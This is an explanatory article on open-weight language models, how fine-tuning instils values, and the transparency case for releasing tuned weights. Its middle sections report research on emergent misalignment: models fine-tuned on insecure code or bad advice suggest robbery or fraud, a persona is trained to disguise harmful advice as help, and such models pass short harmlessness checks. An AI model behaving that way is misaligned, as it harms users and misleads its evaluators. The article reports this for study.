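# Open-weight language models and the transparency argument for releasing fine-tuned models

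## What open weights, fine-tuning and value tuning are

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together determine its output. More than half of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) offered commercially in 2025 were open-weight, according to a count in *AI openness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

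Before releasing a model, a developer usually fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Fine-tuning determines how the model addresses users, which requests it declines and, to some degree, which moral and political views its answers express. Some developers deliberately tune for particular values. Supporters of the transparency argument say these developers should publish the weights, because outsiders could check which values went in and more people could use and change the model. Critics object that no one can take a published model back from people who misuse it, and that publishing it spreads the developers' values to people who did not choose them.

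### From weights to an assistant

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It generates text by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The model calculates the probabilities through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its architecture sets the order of these operations, and its weights are the learned numbers used in them. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines weights similarly, as what the model has learned, laid over its architecture to turn an input into an output.

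The numbers in the file have no labels, so nobody can tell by reading them which ones make the model polite. File sizes vary widely. The smallest of the six K2-Horizon models, which a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence built for phones and similar devices, has about 1.1 billion weights and takes up 2.2 gigabytes, according to the team's technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Willison's blog note *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes.

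Training begins with weights that produce gibberish. In pre-training the developer runs a huge body of text through the model and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly so that the tokens that did come next would have received a higher probability. With $\theta$ for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$, the adjustments push down the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

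At this stage, the largest K2-Horizon model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, and acquired most of its knowledge. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It can write like a priest or an internet troll, and has no consistent manner of its own.

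In current practice, the stages are less distinct than in this textbook account. The K2-Horizon team followed pre-training with a "mid-training" stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens. The model was still trained to predict the next token, but the text included instruction-following examples and transcripts of AI agents at work. After such a stage, a model has already seen a good deal of assistant behaviour before any fine-tuning.

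Fine-tuning is small compared with the initial training. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes the process for two Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The first Apertus generation had learned from 15 trillion tokens, and the team added 4 trillion more for the smaller model. It then fine-tuned on 3.7 million example conversations, of which only about 16,000 showed the model refusing something unsafe. The next stage was practice on about 349,000 tasks with checkable answers. After that the team used preference data, which are pairs of answers marked to show which one the model should favour. It prepared about 246,000 pairs, but the smaller model learned from fresh pairs of its own answers. The last stage, for the smaller model only, used 8,354 prompts and took two hours on 32 machines of the national supercomputer.

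These later stages greatly changed the model's behavior. On a test made up mostly of harmless requests that look suspicious, the smaller model refused 3.6% of requests after training on the example conversations and 81.5% at the end of training. Xu and colleagues warn that some of the test's prompts deserve a refusal, so they report the trend and don't rely on the exact rate.

### Degrees of openness

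A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own machines and let customers send text and receive replies through a website or a programming interface (an API), as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders then have black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and see outputs. They also reach the model only through a surrounding system. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, distinguish the model from this system, which can include standing instructions (a system prompt), a moderation filter and usage logs. A refusal may come from the weights or from one of these additions, and the customer cannot easily tell which.

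According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Moonshot AI also first offered Kimi K3 through an API and promised to release the weights by 27 July 2026. On many benchmarks, K3 finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot AI kept its promise and published the full weights, a detailed technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure, which Lv (2026) lists in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Anyone with the weights has white-box access, which means they can read and change the weights and the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer). They can also fine-tune the model into a derivative of their own. Lv's list doesn't include any training data, neither the pre-training text nor the examples Moonshot AI used to give K3 its manner.

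Moonshot AI's model card for the weights, *Kimi K3*, uses the term "open-weight", but in Lv's report the company calls the same release open-source. The Open Source Initiative would not accept the two terms as synonyms. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and that the developer supply what they need to do so: the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer may withhold data that it cannot share but must still describe it, including how it selected, labelled and filtered the material. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for organisations' open-source offices, list Pythia and OLMo as models that qualify, and Llama and Mixtral as ones that do not.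 For a tuned model, the labelling requirement matters most because the labels on preference data record whose judgement the model learned to follow.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) offers a finer scale. It lists 17 components of a release and sorts models into three classes, each of which requires all the components of the one before.

| Class | What the developer releases |
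|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, technical report, evaluation results, short descriptions of the model and its data; sample outputs if it wishes |
| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, with the code for training, running and evaluating the model, the evaluation data and supporting software |
| I, Open Science | All of Class II, with a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and checkpoints from along the way; further metadata if it wishes |

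The classes measure completeness, meaning how much of the work a developer releases. White and colleagues use "openness" only for the licence, which they treat as either open or not. BLOOM, a model from a large research collaboration, fails their test because its licence restricts what people may do with it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes both this scheme and the Open Source Initiative's as treating openness as a spectrum, but White and colleagues reject that description of their scheme. A developer can reach Class III without releasing any fine-tuning examples. An outsider would then have the tuned weights and a summary of the data, but no record of the tuning.

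A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training recipe. The K2-Horizon team released the final weights of all six models, 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. Outsiders can use this material to follow how the models developed from one stage to the next. However, the 21.6 terabytes are all pre-training data. For the later stages, where most of an assistant's manner forms, the team published only the software that generates the data, so anyone who wants the examples has to run it.

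Some developers publish their fine-tuning data but build on a model whose earlier training data is not public. The Allen Institute for AI, which also makes the fully open OLMo models, published the fine-tuning data, code and recipes for Tülu 3 but built it on Meta's Llama 3.1. Outsiders can read every example the institute added, but they can't see what Llama was trained on before that. For this reason, *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a report on building open search agents, does not call a related model, DR Tulu, "fully open". Tülu 3's release still documents what the last developer added better than the releases of many models with a stronger claim to openness. But tracing where a given attitude in the model came from would also require the missing record of Llama's training.

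### What makes a model value-tuned

A value-tuned model is one that its developer has deliberately fine-tuned to express particular moral, political or cultural values. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model is a clear example. Its developers published a charter of the principles they want the model to follow, which other developers call a constitution or model specification. In the last stage of fine-tuning, a second model compared each answer with the charter and wrote comments on how to bring the answer closer to it. Training then adjusted the weights to reflect those comments.

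Xu and colleagues add "open values" to weights, data, code and recipes as a fifth part of openness. They released the charter, the fine-tuning conversations, the preference pairs and the checkpoints from each stage, so that readers can compare the model before and after. White and colleagues list 17 components, none of which is a statement of values. A developer could therefore earn their highest class without writing down the values it intended the model to have.

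A model also picks up values when nobody sets out to instil any. Developers routinely train models to be helpful and safe, and someone has to decide what counts as a helpful answer or an unsafe request. For the Apertus preference pairs, that decision was largely left to a version of Alibaba's Qwen, which scored answers for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and how well they followed instructions. The charter played no part in the scoring, yet this stage raised the models' scores for agreement with the charter by 22.5 points for the smaller model and 21.3 for the larger. A later stage dedicated to the charter gained the larger model a further 2.4%. By the team's own measure, routine training therefore accounted for most of the larger model's gain, perhaps because a public charter calls for much the same honesty and care as routine scoring criteria.

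The team released the 70-billion-weight Apertus without the charter stage because an early trial of that stage had damaged the model's mathematics. On a strict reading of the definition, only the 8-billion-weight Apertus is value-tuned, though both models moved a long way towards the charter.

Governments can require values too. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer such services to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A company that tunes its model to comply is deliberately value-tuning it, even though the company did not choose the values. If it publishes those weights, users in other countries get the same tuning even though they don't live under that law.

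An outsider who wants to check a model needs a standard to check it against, and some kinds of tuning provide a clearer one than others. A charter states what the developer intended, and a statute states what a government intended, usually in looser terms. After routine helpfulness training, the only standard may be a scoring sheet and the habits of the people or models that applied it, and the developer may never have thought of either as a statement of values.

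### Why release cannot be undone

Moonshot AI moved K3 from hosted access to open weights within a month, but no developer can move a model the other way. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call open-weight release "one-directional". A developer can delete the weights from Hugging Face, the site where most developers post them, but copies that others have already downloaded will keep working because they need no connection to the developer.

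A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer refuse a customer, watch for abuse or withdraw a faulty version, as it could if it hosted the model. The larger Apertus model is a mild example. After the release, the Apertus team traced the damage to the model's mathematical ability to a mismatched setting between two training runs, and the charter stage ran without trouble once the setting was corrected. A host could have moved every user to a corrected model overnight. The Apertus team can publish a corrected model and notify the people who downloaded the old one, because they had to register their agreement to a usage policy first, but it can't make them switch. A developer that comes to regret a passage in its charter is in the same position.

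The permanence of published weights also lets a second researcher repeat a test of a model's values years later on the same model. If a model is only hosted, the host can alter or retire it at any time, and then no one can re-examine the version that a researcher's findings describe.

This asymmetry gives a developer in doubt a reason to wait, since it can still publish a hosted model's weights next year. But waiting has a disadvantage for other people, who must meanwhile rely on what the developer tells them and what they can infer from the model's answers. What does publishing a value-tuned model let others know and do, what harms could result, and who would bear them?

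## How fine-tuning changes a model's values

Most developers fine-tune in two stages, supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training, and either stage can change what the model favours.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses requests paired with example answers. The loss is the one from pre-training, except that developers usually count only the tokens of the answer. Write $x$ for the request, $y$ for the example answer and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives exactly that answer. For each pair, training pushes down

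$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Suppose a user asks whether a country should stop immigration, and the example answer explains both sides without choosing one. Training makes that answer more probable and, because the same weights produce every answer, also makes similar answers to other questions more probable. If thousands of examples avoid taking sides, the model will tend to do the same, even if nobody picked the examples for that reason.

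Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. A popular shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The developer can publish the additions as a separate file or merge them into the model. Several experiments below used this method, which makes them feasible for a university group.

### Preference training

An example answer shows the model what to imitate. Preference data adds an answer to move away from. Rafailov and colleagues introduced a widely used way of training on such pairs, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in 2023. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give its loss, which for a single pair is

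$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy made before this stage. Each logarithm of a ratio is therefore the change in an answer's log-probability since the stage began. The developer chooses the positive constant $\beta$, which scales the difference between the two changes. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

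Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both changes are zero. Since $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose training then raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and lowers the rejected answer's by 5. The difference between the two changes is 10, and multiplying it by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 1. Since $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, the loss is now 0.313.

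A gain of 5 makes the preferred answer about 148 times as probable as before, but in an answer of 100 tokens this takes only a 5% rise in the probability of each token. Training also pushes less strongly to widen the gap as it grows. Widening it by one unit lowers the loss by about 0.05 at the start, but by only about 0.027 at this point.

This loss depends only on the gap. If the preferred answer had fallen by 5 and the rejected one by 15, the loss would still be 0.313, even though both answers would have become less likely. The formula also has no term for the reason behind a preference. If someone swaps the labels on every pair, the same procedure trains the model in the opposite direction.

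In an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the developer first uses the preference data to train a separate reward model that scores answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. A penalty on large changes helps keep the language model close to its starting point.

### From a constitution to training data

Neither loss takes a written principle as input, so a developer with a constitution must first turn it into training examples. Anthropic and OpenAI use such documents to train their assistants' characters but do not disclose the full procedure. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that others can repeat.

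Maiya and colleagues wrote constitutions for 11 personas, each a list of about ten first-person statements. Most of the personas, such as the sarcastic and poetic ones, are mainly about tone, but three have more to do with values. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts humanity's flourishing first, the "loving" persona cares for all living beings, and the "misaligned" persona disguises harmful advice as help. They trained each persona into three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

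To make preference data, the researchers gave the constitution to a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, and told it to act on the traits without mentioning them. This teacher model answered prompts from an existing general collection, along with others written to bring out particular statements in the constitution. The smaller model answered the same prompts without seeing the constitution. The researchers then trained the smaller model using DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, treating the teacher's answers as preferred and the smaller model's answers as rejected. They left the teacher's instructions out of the training data, so the smaller model had to learn to behave this way without being prompted to. The data averaged about 6 million tokens per persona.

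The partly trained model then wrote the material for a last round of supervised fine-tuning. It gave 1,000 answers to each of ten requests for self-description, such as a diary entry or a biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. These 12,000 texts came to about 8 million tokens. Some of the details are not in the constitution. For instance, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

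Models' descriptions of their own personalities are a poor guide to how they behave, so Maiya and colleagues mainly tested which traits the models chose. They told each model to adopt one of two traits from a list of about 150, without saying which. A judge model then read the reply and decided which trait the model had picked. The researchers used 25,000 such choices to rank the traits with Elo, the rating system used in chess. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Traits opposed to a constitution also fell in the rankings, even though the constitutions described only desired traits.

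The trained personas were also hard to remove. An added instruction to stop role-playing often brought back the generic assistant when a persona came only from a system prompt, but the trained models usually stayed in character. In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, the trained model continued it, and a classifier tried to recognise the persona. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.84 after preference training alone, depending on the model, and between 0.86 and 0.95 after the full procedure.

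Maiya and colleagues conclude that the training barely affects general ability, except with the misaligned persona, which was partly designed to give wrong answers. But in their results, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with the flourishing persona, which was meant to tell hard truths.

All three models are small, and GLM 4.5 Air served as both the teacher and the judge of trait choices. Maiya and colleagues partly acknowledge this circularity when they call for human raters. The training also changed the models' style more than the substance of their answers. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style.

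### How little data is enough

Researchers have been changing models' positions with small datasets for years. In 2021, Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on 80 short texts that answered sensitive questions in line with values they had chosen. In 2024, David Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 into left-leaning and right-leaning versions. Models like these could be used for political persuasion.

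In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used training examples whose answers were single digits. They started with 594 statements expressing the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement, security and conformity. They put each statement into several differently worded survey questions, which produced 16,000 examples. Each question asked the model to rate how much the statement motivated it, from 1 to 6. To weaken one value, they set all its ratings to 1 and kept the model's original ratings for the other nine. They also trained a control model on the same questions with no ratings changed.

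They then tested the models on new statements and on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o had labelled each post with the main value at stake and the verdict expected from someone who cared less about that value. In one example, a person who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a friend a large sum. A model that puts less weight on security should be more likely to blame that person. The last column of the table shows how much probability moved towards the expected verdict, compared with the control. Movement towards the opposite verdict counts against a model, and movement towards the remaining verdict earns half credit.

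| Model | Fall in the target value's rating, new statements | Average change in other ratings | Shift on Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 2.26 | 0.31 | 5.08% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.39 | 0.56 | 10.58% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.57 | 0.18 | 18.50% |

The lower ratings are not very surprising because the models were trained on ratings. The shift on the posts is more informative because the training data contained no descriptions of quarrels or judgments of people. When Nie and colleagues turned the same statements into preference pairs and trained with DPO, the average shift was close to zero for two models and in the opposite of the intended direction for Llama.

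The method failed for conformity. All three models rated it lower, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that most of the conformity statements were about following rules and holding back, while statements for other values more often described active goals. When they had the conformity statements rewritten as goals, all three models' verdicts moved in the right direction, though only by 2 to 4%. Rewriting goals as restraint had a larger effect. For universalism (concern for all people and for nature), Qwen's shift went from 14.55% to −11.76%. The rewrites were supposed to change only the framing of each value, so a developer could describe both datasets in the same words and get opposite results.

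These percentages depend on GPT-4o's labels. Two people checked 290 of the labels and found most of them reasonable, with average scores above 4 out of 5. The models chose from three fixed verdicts, so the experiment doesn't show how much their advice would change in open conversation.

### When values set

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models throughout fine-tuning to see when their values changed. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, each with 3 to 8 billion weights, and fine-tuned them on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks. At intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

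Supervised fine-tuning had a large effect early in training. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and that probability was already close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The datasets had the same leanings. In the samples relevant to these topics, 72.3% of the WildChat answers were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca answers were supportive. Developers generally use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and could choose between them without thinking about immigration.

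Preference training on two popular datasets then changed values much less than supervised fine-tuning had. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which seems too strong for some of their results. On climate change, supportive answers rose by 0.20 under PPO and by 0.27 under SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the frozen copy. Still, most answers kept the leaning they had after supervised fine-tuning.

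The likely reason is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mostly in length, tone and style, and seldom in the position they take. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues made 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama's support on immigration by 0.53. When they reversed the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. With the same pairs, SimPO raised support by just 0.15 and PPO left it unchanged, probably because PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

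The preference pairs used for Apertus 1.5 probably differed in substance, which would explain why the preference stage moved both models so far towards the developers' charter.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2026 that supervised fine-tuning had a similarly large role in much bigger models. The team applied only supervised fine-tuning to pre-trained base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On tests of ethical dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks, these models behaved much like the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The team does not claim that this holds for other model families, or even for future versions of Gemini.

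### Values nobody meant to change

In the experiments on installing values, the researchers knew which values they were trying to change. Fine-tuning can also change a model in unexpected ways. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

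In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found it in other fields. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, with 6,000 questions for each. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme to a user who needed money quickly. Every set of wrong answers produced some behaviour of this kind, but the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously absurd advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by skimming the data.

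To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many separate features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. It was more active in the misaligned models than in the others. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their bad behaviour.

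Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including villains. Making a villain more prominent is one way to make insecure code or bad advice more probable, so fine-tuning on such examples strengthens the villain and makes the rest of its behaviour more probable too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

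The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning on ordinary human writing causes misalignment. Vetter and colleagues traced the features back to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. However, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment after fine-tuning on human-written answers to chemistry questions on StackOverflow. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. The question-and-answer form may therefore matter more than whether a person wrote the text, though the two experiments also differ in other ways.

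The effect is also easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues found that a misaligned model could score from 73 to 99 for harmlessness depending on the question, so a developer with a short list of test questions might see nothing wrong. The training method matters too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Drake and Eberstadt, who fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on insecure code and found that low-rank adaptation brought out the misaligned persona, but training all the weights on the same data did not.

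When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in the training data, misalignment appeared only once about 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were incorrect. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code brought the model trained on insecure code almost entirely back to normal, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. Wang and colleagues stress that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to reverse.

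### What this means for disclosure

A small dataset that a developer never publishes can determine what a model favours. Its influence depends partly on when the model trains on it. The 594 statements in Nie and colleagues' survey, or 6,000 pieces of bad car advice, might have little effect if a developer scattered them among the 3.7 million example conversations used for Apertus 1.5. If the model trains on them last, they can change its judgments on subjects they don't mention. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the data near the end of training most carefully.

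A summary of the fine-tuning data would often not reveal that the data could change a model's values. In these experiments, datasets accurately described as "car-maintenance advice" and "general instructions" did so. A constitution is more informative, but the model learns from the examples made to illustrate it. In Maiya and colleagues' procedure, a teacher model determined what each principle meant in practice, and the model in training generated much of the remaining material. Someone who read only the constitution would not see the teacher's interpretations or the generated material.

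Publishing the fine-tuning examples would help a lot, especially with the starting model and the training method, because other people could then repeat the tuning and vary it. But reading the examples may not be enough to explain a model's traits. In a later update, Google DeepMind's team reported that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the supervised data often failed to remove the trait from the model. The traits it studied in Gemini included negative emotion and confusion about the date. An outside reader who looks only for obvious examples of a trait could therefore easily miss where it came from.

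When a developer publishes only the weights, outsiders have to infer from the finished model how it was trained. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves signs of that subject in the model's activations, which gives outsiders some evidence to work from.

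## The transparency argument, premise by premise

Supporters of open release seldom set out the transparency argument in full. As a chain, it has five steps:

1. Developers choose, in fine-tuning, some of the values a model expresses.
2. People who use the model through a host cannot verify what those values are.
3. If the developer publishes the weights, outsiders can verify them.
4. Some outsider will actually do so.
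5. What that person finds will lead to a correction that reaches the model's users.

If all five premises hold, publishing a value-tuned model protects its users from hidden or harmful values better than only hosting it would. A more modest version of the argument ends at the third premise, and its conclusion is only that outsiders could check the model. This version is easier to defend, but being able to check a model has no benefit if nobody checks it.

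The fine-tuning experiments support the claim that developers put values into models, though often without deliberately choosing them. A developer who trains on one general instruction dataset instead of another can shift a model's answers on immigration without intending to. Accidents like this strengthen the case for outside checks, since the developer's own documents won't mention them.

The claim that users cannot verify a hosted model's values is also too strong, because anyone with an account can ask the model several hundred political questions and tally the answers. But the host's system prompt may have shaped those answers, and the host may replace the model within a month.

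Hosts could narrow this gap. In 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells hosted access to its Claude models, told the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz that cloud services increasingly let customers fine-tune models. He added that Anthropic was looking at ways to let customers study activations too, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. Even then, the host would decide which models and tools outsiders could use, and for how long.

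### Who makes the argument

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make a careful version of the argument. They point out that the developer of a closed model decides alone what counts as acceptable behaviour, even as people increasingly rely on such models for information. Anyone who builds on an open model can decide differently. They claim only that weights make "some forms" of transparency possible, by letting researchers, auditors and journalists examine the models more deeply, and they add that access doesn't guarantee transparency.

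Kapoor and colleagues rely partly on historical evidence. Outside researchers, including members of the groups that a technology harms most, have repeatedly found problems that developers missed. They cite Latanya Sweeney's work on online advertising, Safiya Noble's on search engines, and Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's on commercial face-analysis software. However, these researchers all studied products whose owners kept the inner workings private, so their work is good evidence for the value of outside scrutiny but weaker evidence that such scrutiny requires access to the weights.

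Kapoor and colleagues also cite a 2023 index in which developers of major open models tended to be more transparent than developers of closed ones. But this may only be because companies that like to disclose information are also more willing to publish weights.

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, ask for disclosure of an earlier stage, focusing on the reward models used in some kinds of preference training. Developers had rarely released these models or tested them rigorously. Outsiders can look for weaknesses in a hosted chatbot but not in the private reward model used to train it, which the developer may use again to train the next assistant.

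In the research Lambert and colleagues reviewed, reward models agreed with people's judgments only about 60 to 75% of the time, so the instructions given to human labellers are an unreliable guide to which responses a reward model will score highly. Lambert and colleagues want developers to share more about reward models through open or partly open releases, and to tell users which preferences a model is meant to reflect.

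Lambert and colleagues also warned that direct preference optimisation, then new, would make the encoding of values more opaque because it does not use a reward model. If a developer used this method, the closest substitute for a reward model is the preference data. Whether or not the developer trained a reward model, publishing only the finished assistant's weights would not give Lambert and colleagues what they asked for.

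The boldest version of the argument is in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to US policymakers dated 24 July. A week earlier, Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, prompting talk in Washington of a crackdown on Chinese AI (Shepard 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*). The 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. By 2 August there were 235 (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

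Most of the letter is about access, competition and customers' control over their technology. In the passage on safety, the signatories write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They argue that open weights let a broad community examine models' behaviour, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards and improve the models. This argument covers every step from examination to correction, but the signatories give no example of a language model that outsiders corrected in this way. They concede that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

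The letter doesn't mention moral or political values. Tse and colleagues come closer when they list what independent researchers could look for in an open-weight model. Their list includes biases, as well as differences between what a developer claims and how the model behaves, and a published charter is one such claim.

### Why the tuned model matters

A developer could publish only a base model and still call the release open-weight. But outsiders who tested that model would learn little about the values of the fine-tuned assistant that people use.

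Publishing only the tuned model helps, but it doesn't show where the model's values came from. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 60% of a tuned model's answers about immigration are supportive. If the base model's figure was 55%, the developer mostly left an existing leaning alone. If it was 20%, fine-tuning produced most of the leaning. Someone with both models can tell these cases apart by asking them the same questions.

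The comparison can also go beyond answers. With $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$ for the two sets of weights, the difference

$$\Delta\theta = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

contains every change that training made between them. These numbers have no labels either, but a researcher can add part of the difference back to the base model and see what changes. Lambert and colleagues suggest comparing the reward model as well, to see how each stage changes a model's biases.

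The comparison depends on which model the developer calls the base model. If that model's training already included assistant transcripts, the comparison will miss any values the model picked up from them. The Apertus checkpoints allow a finer comparison. Base models also don't reliably answer questions, so researchers must word their prompts carefully to get comparable answers.

### The comparison with open-source software

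The letter's signatories base much of their case on the history of software. They cite programmers in the 1980s who rejected the idea that companies had to control their code tightly, and note that open-source software now supports most of the internet. They say this history proves that transparency can be more secure than secrecy.

Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, which programmers write in a form people can understand. A reader who finds a faulty line can propose a replacement. The project's maintainers check it and add it to the shared version, which users install and later fixes build on.

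Amodei objects that the first of these steps has no equivalent in AI. "Here we can't see inside the model," he told Kantrowitz, contrasting weights with source code. He added that the benefits of many people working on the same thing and combining their contributions don't quite carry over to AI. He also called open source a "red herring". Fortune (2025) presents that remark as following from the opacity of language models, but in the transcript Amodei is answering a question about whether free models threaten Anthropic's business. He answers that he judges a rival model by how good it is, whether or not its weights are public.

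He is right that nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code. They are more like a compiled program, the file that a computer runs, than the source code behind it. Open-source licences also fit weights poorly because, as White and colleagues note, they were designed for code, whereas a model's parameters are data. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a related criticism, that the name "open-source AI" often overstates how transparent a release is.

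Researchers who have the weights can also check a model by experimenting on it. They can run it thousands of times without the host's filters, record its activations, strengthen or weaken a feature, and fine-tune it to see what changes. Outside researchers found features like OpenAI's "toxic persona" in four open-weight models this way. Such experiments can reveal a great deal about a model's values, though less directly than reading a line of code would.

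Amodei's point about contributions adding up is harder to answer. Two programmers can usually fix different parts of a program and keep both fixes, but two teams that fine-tune the same model change many of the same weights, and combining their results may undo some of what each achieved. Kapoor and colleagues mention merging models as a research direction that might bring some of the benefits of open-source collaboration.

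The software comparison also has a security problem, because publishing a flaw helps both the defenders who fix it and the attackers who exploit it. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), disclosure in software often helps defenders more, but it isn't safe to assume the same for AI, especially for very capable models. This matters less for many questions about values. Someone who learns that a model leans towards one side on immigration gains little they could use in an attack, but learning how a model refuses dangerous requests could help someone remove the refusals.

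People also disagree more about what counts as a fault in a model's values than about what counts as a fault in software. Programmers nearly always agree that a hole in a password check is a fault. But if an auditor shows that a model gives neutral answers about abortion, some users will want this corrected, others will want it left alone, and the developer may say it was intended. A charter helps because outsiders can show that the model departs from it, but they can't use it to settle whether the charter itself is right.

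### From finding a fault to correcting it

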